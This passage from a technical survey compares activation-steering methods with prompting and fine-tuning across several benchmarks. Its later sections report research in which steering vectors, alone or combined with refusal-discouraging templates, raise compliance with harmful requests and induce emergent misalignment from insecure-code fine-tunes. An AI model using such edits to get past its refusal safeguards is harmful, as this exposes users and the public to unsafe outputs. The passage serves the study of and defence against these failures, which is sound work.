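The gap depends heavily on the limit. At 0.3, Concept Sliders barely beat the preview method, and DAO succeeded more than twice as often as either. At 0.5, Concept Sliders came within six points of DAO. Yamamoto and colleagues did not include an added vector, so their results support this way of comparing methods more than they support any activation edit.

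### Emotion in a speech model

Kuli (2026) steered the emotion in the voice of Moshi, a full-duplex speech model (one that listens and speaks at the same time), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*. Moshi produces 12.5 frames of audio per second, along with a running text of what it says.

To build the vectors, Kuli had Moshi process recordings of ten speakers as though it were producing the speech itself. He took the difference in means between each emotion and neutral speech, using 800 clips per emotion, and scaled it to unit length. He added this vector at layers 0, 8 and 24 at every frame, with a strength proportional to each layer's typical norm.

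In one test, Moshi read 720 emotionally neutral sentences, so that only the delivery could change. In another, it replied freely to emotional speech. The table gives an emotion classifier's scores, from 0 to 1, for the target emotion and for happiness. The last column gives the word error rate, which measures how much a speech recogniser's transcript of Moshi's speech differed from the sentence. Without steering, it was 24.3%.

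| Target emotion | Real recordings | Steered, set sentences | Steered, free replies | Happiness score, set sentences | Word errors, set sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.717 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happy | 0.633 | 0.481 | 0.331 | 0.481 | 61.8% |
| Sad | 0.448 | 0.650 | 0.313 | 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprised | 0.458 | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.463 | 71.5% |

Sadness was the only emotion to score higher than real recordings, and only on set sentences. In free replies, it reached 70% of the real recordings' score. The higher score on set sentences may also be partly due to the classifier, which rated the real sad recordings almost as neutral as sad.

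In both tests, the vectors for anger and surprise made Moshi sound more happy than angry or surprised. Random vectors of the same length had little effect on emotion or word errors. The emotion vectors therefore carried information about emotion, but three of them had much the same effect.

Kuli traced this to the angles between the vectors. He built each vector twice, once from each of two separate groups of five speakers. At layer 24, the two versions of the anger vector had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two versions of the happiness vector had a cosine of 0.60, against 0.59 between happiness and surprise. The two versions of the sadness vector had a cosine at least 0.58 higher than that between sadness and any other emotion.

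Moshi's activations do differ between the emotions that steering failed to separate. A linear probe at layer 24 could tell anger, happiness and surprise apart with 67.8% accuracy, twice the rate expected from guessing. As with some behaviours in text models, a classifier could find a distinction that the difference in means did not capture.

Removing part of the component that the emotion vectors share helped only with anger. When Kuli removed half of it and rescaled the vector, the anger score rose from 0.184 to 0.288, the happiness score fell from 0.334 to 0.162, and word errors fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to 0.016. The surprise score fell from 0.139 to 0.044 with half removed, so the shared component seems to produce most of the surprise vector's effect.

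### Speech recognition and other audio tasks

Adding a vector can also set which task a speech model performs. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen2-Audio 7B and Phi-4-Multimodal, which take in speech and write text. For speech recognition, they paired the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions for other tasks, such as summarising or translating. They took the difference in mean activations between the two sets, at the last token of the prompt, as the transcription vector. They built vectors for recognising emotions and captioning sounds in the same way, and added each vector at a single layer.

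In Qwen2-Audio, with no written instruction, steering only the text tokens gave a word error rate of 14.9% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Steering the audio tokens as well reduced it to 8.4%, although the researchers had expected that this might damage the sound information.

The table compares a written prompt, the vector alone, and both together. Lower is better in the first four rows, which give error rates, and higher is better in the last two. Error rates can exceed 100% when a model writes far more text than the recording contains.

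| Task | Qwen2-Audio: prompt | Vector | Both | Phi-4: prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, word errors (%) | 2.94 | 6.03 | 2.52 | 2.26 | 2.11 | 1.78 |
| French, character errors (%) | 9.1 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 20.5 | 12.2 | 3.6 |
| Hindi, character errors (%) | 51.7 | 73.3 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 72.4 | 37.9 |
| Russian, character errors (%) | 22.7 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 91.1 | 179.8 | 91.4 |
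| Emotion recognition, accuracy (%) | 70.0 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Sound captions, similarity to reference (CIDEr) | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The vector was usually a poor replacement for the prompt, but adding it to the prompt improved results on every test in Qwen2-Audio and on all but two in Phi-4. The two exceptions were Russian transcription and the caption measure shown here. For captioning in Qwen2-Audio, however, the vector worked best without a prompt. Baroudi and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to describe a recording when it has no instruction.

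With the vector alone, the models often transcribed a recording correctly and then kept writing invented text. Adding the prompt prevented this. The models also often wrote Russian or Arabic in Latin letters, even when the prompt named the right script. Baroudi and colleagues built another vector to correct the script, using 30 translated sentences and no audio. Adding it to the prompt and the transcription vector cut Phi-4's character error rate for Russian from 91.4% to 62.2% and Qwen2-Audio's for Arabic from 45.9% to 40.5%. It did not help Phi-4 with Arabic, which the model does not support; the error rate rose from 100.6% to 102.4%.

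## How the methods compare on control and lost ability

Most of the comparisons described so far come from papers that introduce one of the methods being compared. Each paper uses its own models, tasks and strength settings, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. Two large benchmarks, AxBench and SteerScope, run the same tests on many methods, including prompting and fine-tuning.

### Comparing curves instead of single settings

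Which method does better can depend on the strength setting. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of personality traits in Qwen2.5 7B, difference in means slightly beat a trained fixed vector at a coherence score of 80. When both had to match the higher coherence of prompting, the trained vector scored 48.8 and difference in means scored 34.8.

Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting efficacy against side effects at each strength and joining the points into a curve. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. If two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how much of the behaviour the user needs. A prompt has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point. A steering method clearly beats the prompt only if some setting on its curve dominates that point.

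### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the first large comparison of this kind. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at each of two layers, with 144 training examples per concept. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, chose the best one using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The table gives the benchmark's overall score, the harmonic mean of its three ratings, rounded to two decimals.

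| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
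| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Prompting scored highest on average, by a clear margin in the larger model. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the table does not show that activation edits in general perform worse than fine-tuning. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as difference in means but steered much worse, which fits Garg and colleagues' argument that a good detector can be a poor steering vector.

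Later methods scored higher than prompting on this measure. At layer 20, A-PSR, the version of PSR that steers every layer, scored 0.871 in the 2B model and 1.120 in the 9B model. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the improvement over prompting came entirely from stronger concept expression, and that the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Because the score is a harmonic mean, an answer that leaves out the concept scores 0 however good it is otherwise, while one rated 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 1.5. A method can therefore raise its average by forcing the concept into more answers, even if this makes them somewhat less relevant.

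In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor descriptions of their features. They matched features to the tags people had given Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA's AxBench score but remained behind prompting. Their procedure keeps only the features that best match a tag, so it shows that some features steer well. A user who wants a particular concept may still find no suitable feature.

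Jørgensen and Hansen also think prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable when judging how well a method has found a model's concepts, but it matters less to someone who only wants the model to behave a certain way.

### SteerScope

AxBench measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures eleven. It also has one measure of efficacy and three that cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data, for 15 in total. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods with 500 concepts on the same two Gemma models as AxBench, and applied every single-layer method at layer 20.

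The side effects include changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, obedience to formatting instructions and truthfulness. Two more measures cover social bias, and the last two cover compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

combined side effect = (d₁ + … + d₁₁) / 11, where d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range

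The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on the 0–2 scale and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 50% both give d = 0.1.

In both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger combined side effect. A-PSR, the strongest contender, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It was more effective than prompting but also more damaging, so neither was better on both measures.

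Yang and colleagues suggest that learned interventions generally had better curves than methods without training because training rewards the right output, whereas a direction computed from activation averages doesn't directly constrain behaviour.

Some weak interventions improved abilities they were not meant to change, such as MMLU accuracy. Reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they depended on the direction and not just on the disturbance being small.

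The next table gives three of the measures for 50 text concepts with English prompts. Each method uses the one strength that gave its best overall score. The "written prompt" is an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. The "fixed prompt" is an instruction to include content related to the concept even if it makes no sense. The random control adds a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels.

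| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
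| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Random control | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Fine-tuning had no general advantage over activation edits. In the 9B model, A-PSR produced 1.41 points of concept expression and LoRA produced 0.82, with nearly the same loss of relevance and fluency. In the 2B model, A-PSR again produced more concept expression than LoRA but lost more relevance and fluency. Plain addition in the 2B model lost almost as much relevance as LoRA but produced less than a third of LoRA's gain in concept expression.

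### Plain addition against rotation

In both models, Spherical Steering did worse than adding the difference in means. In the 2B model, it produced about a quarter of the concept gain but reduced fluency almost as much. In the 9B model, its gain was no larger than that of the random control.

In You and colleagues' own tests, by contrast, Spherical Steering beat addition on truthfulness. The settings may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used a gate with κ = 20 and β = 0.1. Under You and colleagues' formula, this gate steers a token only if its concept score is below about −0.005, so if most tokens had positive scores, most would not have been steered. You and colleagues also got much better written answers from steering three layers than from one.

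Angular Steering did poorly in another independent comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested it alongside addition and a new method, CCS. CCS also adds a fixed vector, but first filters out directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The personality and emotion scores are the highest each method reached while fluency and relevance stayed above 85%.

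| Method | AxBench concepts (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) | Truthful × informative (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| Angular Steering | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 | 82.1 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

Angular Steering barely changed personality or emotion, possibly because little of the activation lay in its plane of rotation. It may also matter that the paper reporting this result steers only one layer per model, while Vu and Nguyen steered throughout the network. In Vu and Nguyen's own tests, rotation and addition performed almost equally well. Together, these results give no reason to expect rotation to beat addition by default, but they don't show that a well-tuned rotation must do worse.

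### Other languages and small training sets

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The first two columns of the table show how much of the overall gain in English remained in those languages. The last two show the overall gain when each method had only 24 labelled examples per concept, which the two prompts do not use.

| Method | Gain kept, 2B | Gain kept, 9B | Gain from 24 examples, 2B | Gain from 24 examples, 9B |
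|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 100% | 95% | 0.785 | 1.062 |
| Fixed prompt | 98% | 86% | 0.620 | 1.061 |
| A-PSR | 92% | 96% | 0.628 | 0.914 |
| LoReFT | 79% | 80% | 0.534 | 0.587 |
| LoRA | 92% | 94% | 0.392 | 0.095 |
| Difference in means | 46% | 88% | 0.027 | 0.209 |
| Spherical Steering | – | – | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Steering usually still increased concept expression in other languages, but relevance and fluency often fell more than in English. In the 2B model, difference in means raised concept expression by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. A steering strength that is acceptable in English can therefore be too high in another language.

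With 24 examples in the 9B model, A-PSR gained over four times as much as difference in means, because its full effect is so much larger. Difference in means is known for needing little data, and it did keep a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR needed more to approach its own. The advantage of difference in means is that finding the vector takes little compute.

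The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* built vectors for ten concepts from training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. An unfiltered vector's score fell by 46% because the vector pointed largely towards the topic, while the score of the paper's method, CCS, fell by 12%.

### Lost accuracy at a default setting

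*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's commercial tool, Auto Steer, at the strength Goodfire recommends. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets those features to chosen values.

Sprejer and colleagues made 14 such requests of two Llama models while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

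| Method | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. The loss varied by request. In the 8B model, a request for an educational style cut accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, while a request for concise answers lowered it only to 60.8%. Answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so some of the loss came from formatting errors.

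This comparison tests each method at a single setting, a weakness that curves are meant to avoid. The prompt left accuracy intact but hardly changed behaviour, especially in the 70B model, and nobody knows how much accuracy Auto Steer would have lost at a strength low enough to have the same small effect. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that a lower strength might preserve more accuracy. Still, the result shows that a vendor's default setting can be far too strong.

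### How secure the lead of prompting is

SteerScope's main result is based on weighting eleven side effects equally. To test whether this choice mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had a setting that was both more effective and less damaging than the written prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, at least 99.8% of draws produced no such setting. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. The result therefore isn't caused by equal weighting, but a user who cares about only one or two abilities may find a steering method that beats the prompt.

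A single judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scores concept expression, relevance and fluency. In an earlier check with five people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between pairs of people. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of answers, but a consistent bias, such as one toward blunt mentions of the concept, would not. Seven of the eleven side effects are measured without a judge model.

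Using layer 20 probably hurt plain addition in the 2B model, where that layer is 77% of the way through the network. In Wu and colleagues' results for that model, difference in means scored 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.18 at layer 20. In the 9B model, layer 20 is near the middle and was the better of the two layers they tried, but difference in means still scored far below prompting.

For its tables, SteerScope also chose each method's strength on the same questions it used for scoring in English. This overlap favours steering, because a prompt has no strength to tune, so the overlap can't explain why prompting did well. Raj's results suggest the bias is small for efficacy, since gains on tuning questions and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. The bias is probably larger for side effects, which often exceeded Raj's tightest limit on new questions.

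SteerScope also puts steering at a disadvantage by using one strength for every concept at each point on a curve. The best strength differs between concepts, so some are steered too weakly and others too strongly. Tuning the strength separately for each concept, as AxBench did, might bring the steering curves closer to the prompt's results.

Some methods also had less training data than their designers intended. For example, SteerScope trained FLAS on 500 concepts, but Jin and colleagues found that FLAS needed between 1,900 and 5,500 to outperform prompting on new concepts.

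Both models are small and belong to one family. In AxBench, prompting improved far more than LoReFT did between the 2B and 9B models, so prompting's lead might grow in larger models. But Auto Steer did less damage to the 70B Llama model than to the 8B one. SteerScope has no results at that scale, so it can't show how prompting's lead would change.

The kind of task may matter most. Most AxBench concepts are things a user can easily ask for. On personality, emotion and truthfulness, even the plain difference in means beat prompting in Gemma 2 9B, as the table of CCS results shows. A panel of 23 people broadly confirmed the paper's automatic ranking, but only on AxBench concepts. The prompt was a single short instruction, while the steering methods had settings tuned for each concept. The paper also measured few side effects.

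Heyman and Vandeputte controlled for one side effect, loss of coherence, more fairly by comparing methods at the level of coherence that prompting reached. On the three personality traits, A-PSR narrowly beat prompting in two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7) and clearly beat it in Qwen (83.9 against 71.6). Difference in means scored no more than 35 in any of the three models.

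### What an adjustable strength adds

Yang and colleagues argue that steering remains useful because its strength is adjustable and it can reach levels of concept expression that prompting does not. Their results support the claim about expression in the 2B model, where A-PSR gained 1.31 points and the better prompt gained 0.96. In the 9B model, however, the crude fixed prompt gained 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41, but A-PSR lost less than half as much relevance.

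Changing a prompt's wording gives some control over how strong the behaviour is, but only in coarse and unpredictable steps. The fixed prompt was weaker than the written one in the 2B model and much stronger in the 9B model. Users can raise a steering coefficient gradually until the behaviour is strong enough, though they have to find the right value for each model and concept.

A user can also combine prompting with steering. On twelve kinds of formatting instruction, Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting alone succeeded 62–86% of the time in four models. Adding single-layer PSR raised this to 83–93% but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. A trained fixed vector did little by itself, but it raised the success rate by 6 to 16 percentage points when the prompt also contained the instruction.

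## Effects on safety behaviour and reliability

A vector meant to change one trait can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, flatters its user or invents facts. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) calls these unintended changes entanglement. SteerScope averages them with losses of fluency and knowledge, while other studies measure them separately.

### Overlapping directions

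Entanglement may arise because superposition makes the directions for different behaviours overlap. If the unit directions s and u for two behaviours have a cosine of 0.3, adding 5s to any activation also raises its component along u by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If the cosine were −0.3, that component would fall by 1.5.

The effect of steering on other features depends on the operation as well as the direction. Ablating s lowers an activation's component along u by 0.3 times its component along s. An activation with a component of 2 along s therefore loses 0.6 along u, and one with no component along s is unchanged. Rotating an activation towards s can weaken even a feature that doesn't overlap with s, because rotation shrinks the rest of the activation. A study that only adds vectors therefore can't show whether another operation along the same direction would do less harm.

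### Refusal and unrelated traits

Refusal is the best-studied case. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters by adding difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. None of the vectors was explicitly about refusal. They then gave the models harmful requests, either as plain text or inside one of two simple templates designed to discourage refusal, and used a judge model to count how many requests produced an unsafe answer.

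Steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points with plain requests, but often raised it by more than 30 points with the templates. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. In one example with Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 4% without steering, 42% with a self-awareness vector and 80% with the vector and a template.

The meaning of a trait was a poor predictor of its vector's effect. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models comply more, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them comply less. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction, which Li and colleagues computed from activations on harmful and harmless instructions, was a better predictor. Under one of the templates, this cosine correlated with the vector's effect on unsafe answers at between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six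 models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. At a strength of 1, lowering the cosine by 0.1 corresponded to about 4 more unsafe answers per hundred in Llama 2 7B and 19 more in Qwen2.5 32B. However, they did not scale their vectors to equal length, and a longer vector changes refusal more at the same cosine, so vector length may explain part of the difference.

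Steering sometimes reduced unsafe answers without making the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly in the refusal direction and sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The self-awareness vector reduced such refusals.

### Repairing the vector

Li and colleagues removed the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction before adding the vector, but this shrank the average change in unsafe answers by only 15–25% in the five larger models. In Qwen2.5 14B under one template, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Removing the overlap should have prevented most of the harm if the overlap were the cause. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. The cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction is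 therefore more useful as a warning of harm than as a full explanation of it.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead used gradient descent to find a direction to remove from the steering vector. Their training objective rewards refusal of harmful requests, subject to two constraints. After the removal, the vector must produce nearly the same outputs as the original on prompts about the intended trait, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The weight on each constraint rises when the vector violates it and falls otherwise.

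Vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness were tested with seven kinds of harmful prompt, three of which had not been used in training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B: average | Worst case | Qwen2.5 14B: average | Worst case | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
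| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the standard refusal direction. Li and Kasneci also report that the repaired vectors still worked as intended and had little effect on false refusals. They conclude that the harm comes from a separable part of the vector.

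The results show that the repair works more clearly than they support this explanation, because removing a direction can also give the vector a new effect. Suppose the first coordinate carries the intended trait, the second carries refusal, and the steering vector is (4, −3). Removing its component along (0.6, −0.8) leaves (1.12, 0.84), and rescaling that to the original length gives (4, 3). The vector still adds 4 units of the trait, but it now adds 3 units of refusal instead of subtracting 3. Something similar may have happened in Qwen2.5 7B, which gave fewer unsafe answers with the repaired vector than with no steering. The training objective allows this because it keeps improving as refusal rises above its normal level.

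### Broad misalignment

A model fine-tuned on narrow unsafe examples, such as code with security holes, sometimes becomes harmful on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether a steering vector can transfer the effect to a model without the harmful training.

The researchers fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same coding prompts, without the answers, and averaged the difference in activations. They added this average difference to the original model's activations at two to four layers, at a strength of 3, while it read a prompt and wrote its first three tokens. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

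| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model, and the ranking was the same on a second benchmark. In Qwen3.5 27B, the effect appeared in all 16 request categories across the two benchmarks. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

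Both benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests, so the results show that safeguards weakened across many subjects. They provide less evidence that the model's goals or values changed more generally, which studies of emergent misalignment usually test with open-ended questions.

When the researchers steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5 27B, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. It fell because only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent at that strength, not because the model had become safe again.

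### Whether any vector would do the same

As a control, the researchers built a vector in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code. In Qwen3.5 27B, this vector produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and nearly all answers were coherent. The effect therefore depends on which fine-tuned model the vector is built from. But they did not scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may also have been a smaller edit.

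Steering in random directions can also weaken safeguards. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to harm was about as risky. Overlap with a single refusal direction is unlikely to explain all of this, because in 4,096 dimensions, adding 64 units along a random direction typically changes the component along any other given direction by only about 1 unit. A large enough disturbance may weaken refusal whatever its direction.

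### Drift across nine kinds of behaviour

The comparisons by Li and colleagues, by Li and Kasneci and in the misalignment study cover only added vectors. Siu and colleagues also test other operations and measure a wider range of side effects. Their benchmark covers nine areas with 18 datasets: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and factuality, and normative judgement. The social behaviours are flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations.

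Siu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They used five methods:

- DIM ablates a difference in means at every layer.
- ACE sets the component along a difference in means to its average on the contrasting examples, at one layer.
- CAA adds a difference in means built from two-choice questions.
- PCA adds a principal component of the activations.
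- LAT adds principal components of differences between randomly paired activations, at several layers.

Entanglement here is the root mean square of the score changes in the areas that steering was not meant to affect. If two scores change by 3 and 4 points, entanglement is √((3² + 4²)/2), or about 3.5 points. The table averages over models and methods and leaves out political views, where neither direction of change counts as harm.

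| Area that changed | Steered to refuse less | Steered to hallucinate less | Steered to show less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Changes for the worse made up about 84% of the total squared change. The main exception was honesty and factuality, which mostly improved when steering reduced refusal. Individual changes could be much larger than these averages. One social behaviour worsened by as much as 76%, and steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. The figures for social behaviours are less certain than the rest because a model judged the answers, and its agreement with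 people was only moderately high.

Refusal barely changed when Siu and colleagues steered hallucination or bias, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results. The difference probably comes from the tests. Siu and colleagues used plain requests, for which Li and colleagues also found smaller effects, and they discarded settings that greatly disturbed the model's ordinary output.

### What the comparison says about operations

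For reducing refusal, DIM and ACE had much better ratios of intended to unintended change (4.6 to 9.7) than the three additive methods (−0.7 to 0.9). But most of the additive edits were probably too small, so the difference is weaker evidence for removing or setting a component than it appears. The additive methods used unit vectors with coefficients no larger than 3, while Kelkar and colleagues' best coefficients for unit vectors were 200 and 2,000, though in larger models and for a different behaviour.

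The methods also differ in their examples, layers and token positions. DIM and ACE compute the direction the same way, and ACE had the better ratio in both models where Siu and colleagues could compare them (7.9 against 6.7 in Llama and 9.7 against 4.6 in Qwen). But DIM edits every layer and ACE edits only one, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the operation.

No single method was best in every case. PCA had the best ratio for hallucination in Llama, and LAT had the best for bias in Gemma and Qwen. Two directions for the same behaviour can also have different side effects. In Llama, PCA and CAA both reduced unsupported claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while CAA increased them.

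### Filtering and conditional steering

Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength in three ways. The standard setting rejects any choice that changes next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. The second drops this filter. The third replaces the filter with a CAST-style gate, which applies the edit only to prompts that resemble the target ones.

Dropping the filter increased the intended effect on refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. Conditional steering kept the larger effect on refusal and brought entanglement back almost to the standard level. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement. It did poorly on bias because the bias test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate its gate, so the gate opened when it should have stayed closed.

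Gating also can't prevent side effects on the prompts where steering is applied. In Llama, conditional steering meant to stop the model from contradicting the supplied text still weakened refusal, increased explicit bias and worsened moral judgements.

### Reliability when the prompt changes

A vector that works in a clean test may fail when someone words the question differently. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose each method's strength once, on separate data, and kept it fixed while they changed the prompts. They tested only added vectors, including contrastive activation addition (CAA) and a version of inference-time intervention (ITI) that adds a probe's direction to the residual stream.

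They count control as usable if it passes three tests:

- On ordinary prompts, the intended answer must have an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's. Accuracy must also rise by at least 5 points, and the results must not vary too much.
- Accuracy on general benchmarks must not fall by more than 2 points.
- Under every stress test, the intended answer must keep at least 80% of its probability.

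The stress tests included giving the model a role, telling it to take a fixed viewpoint, labelling the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and writing the question in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The table shows the average probability of the intended answer on the refusal questions.

| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | Role | Viewpoint | New labels | Base64 |
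|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
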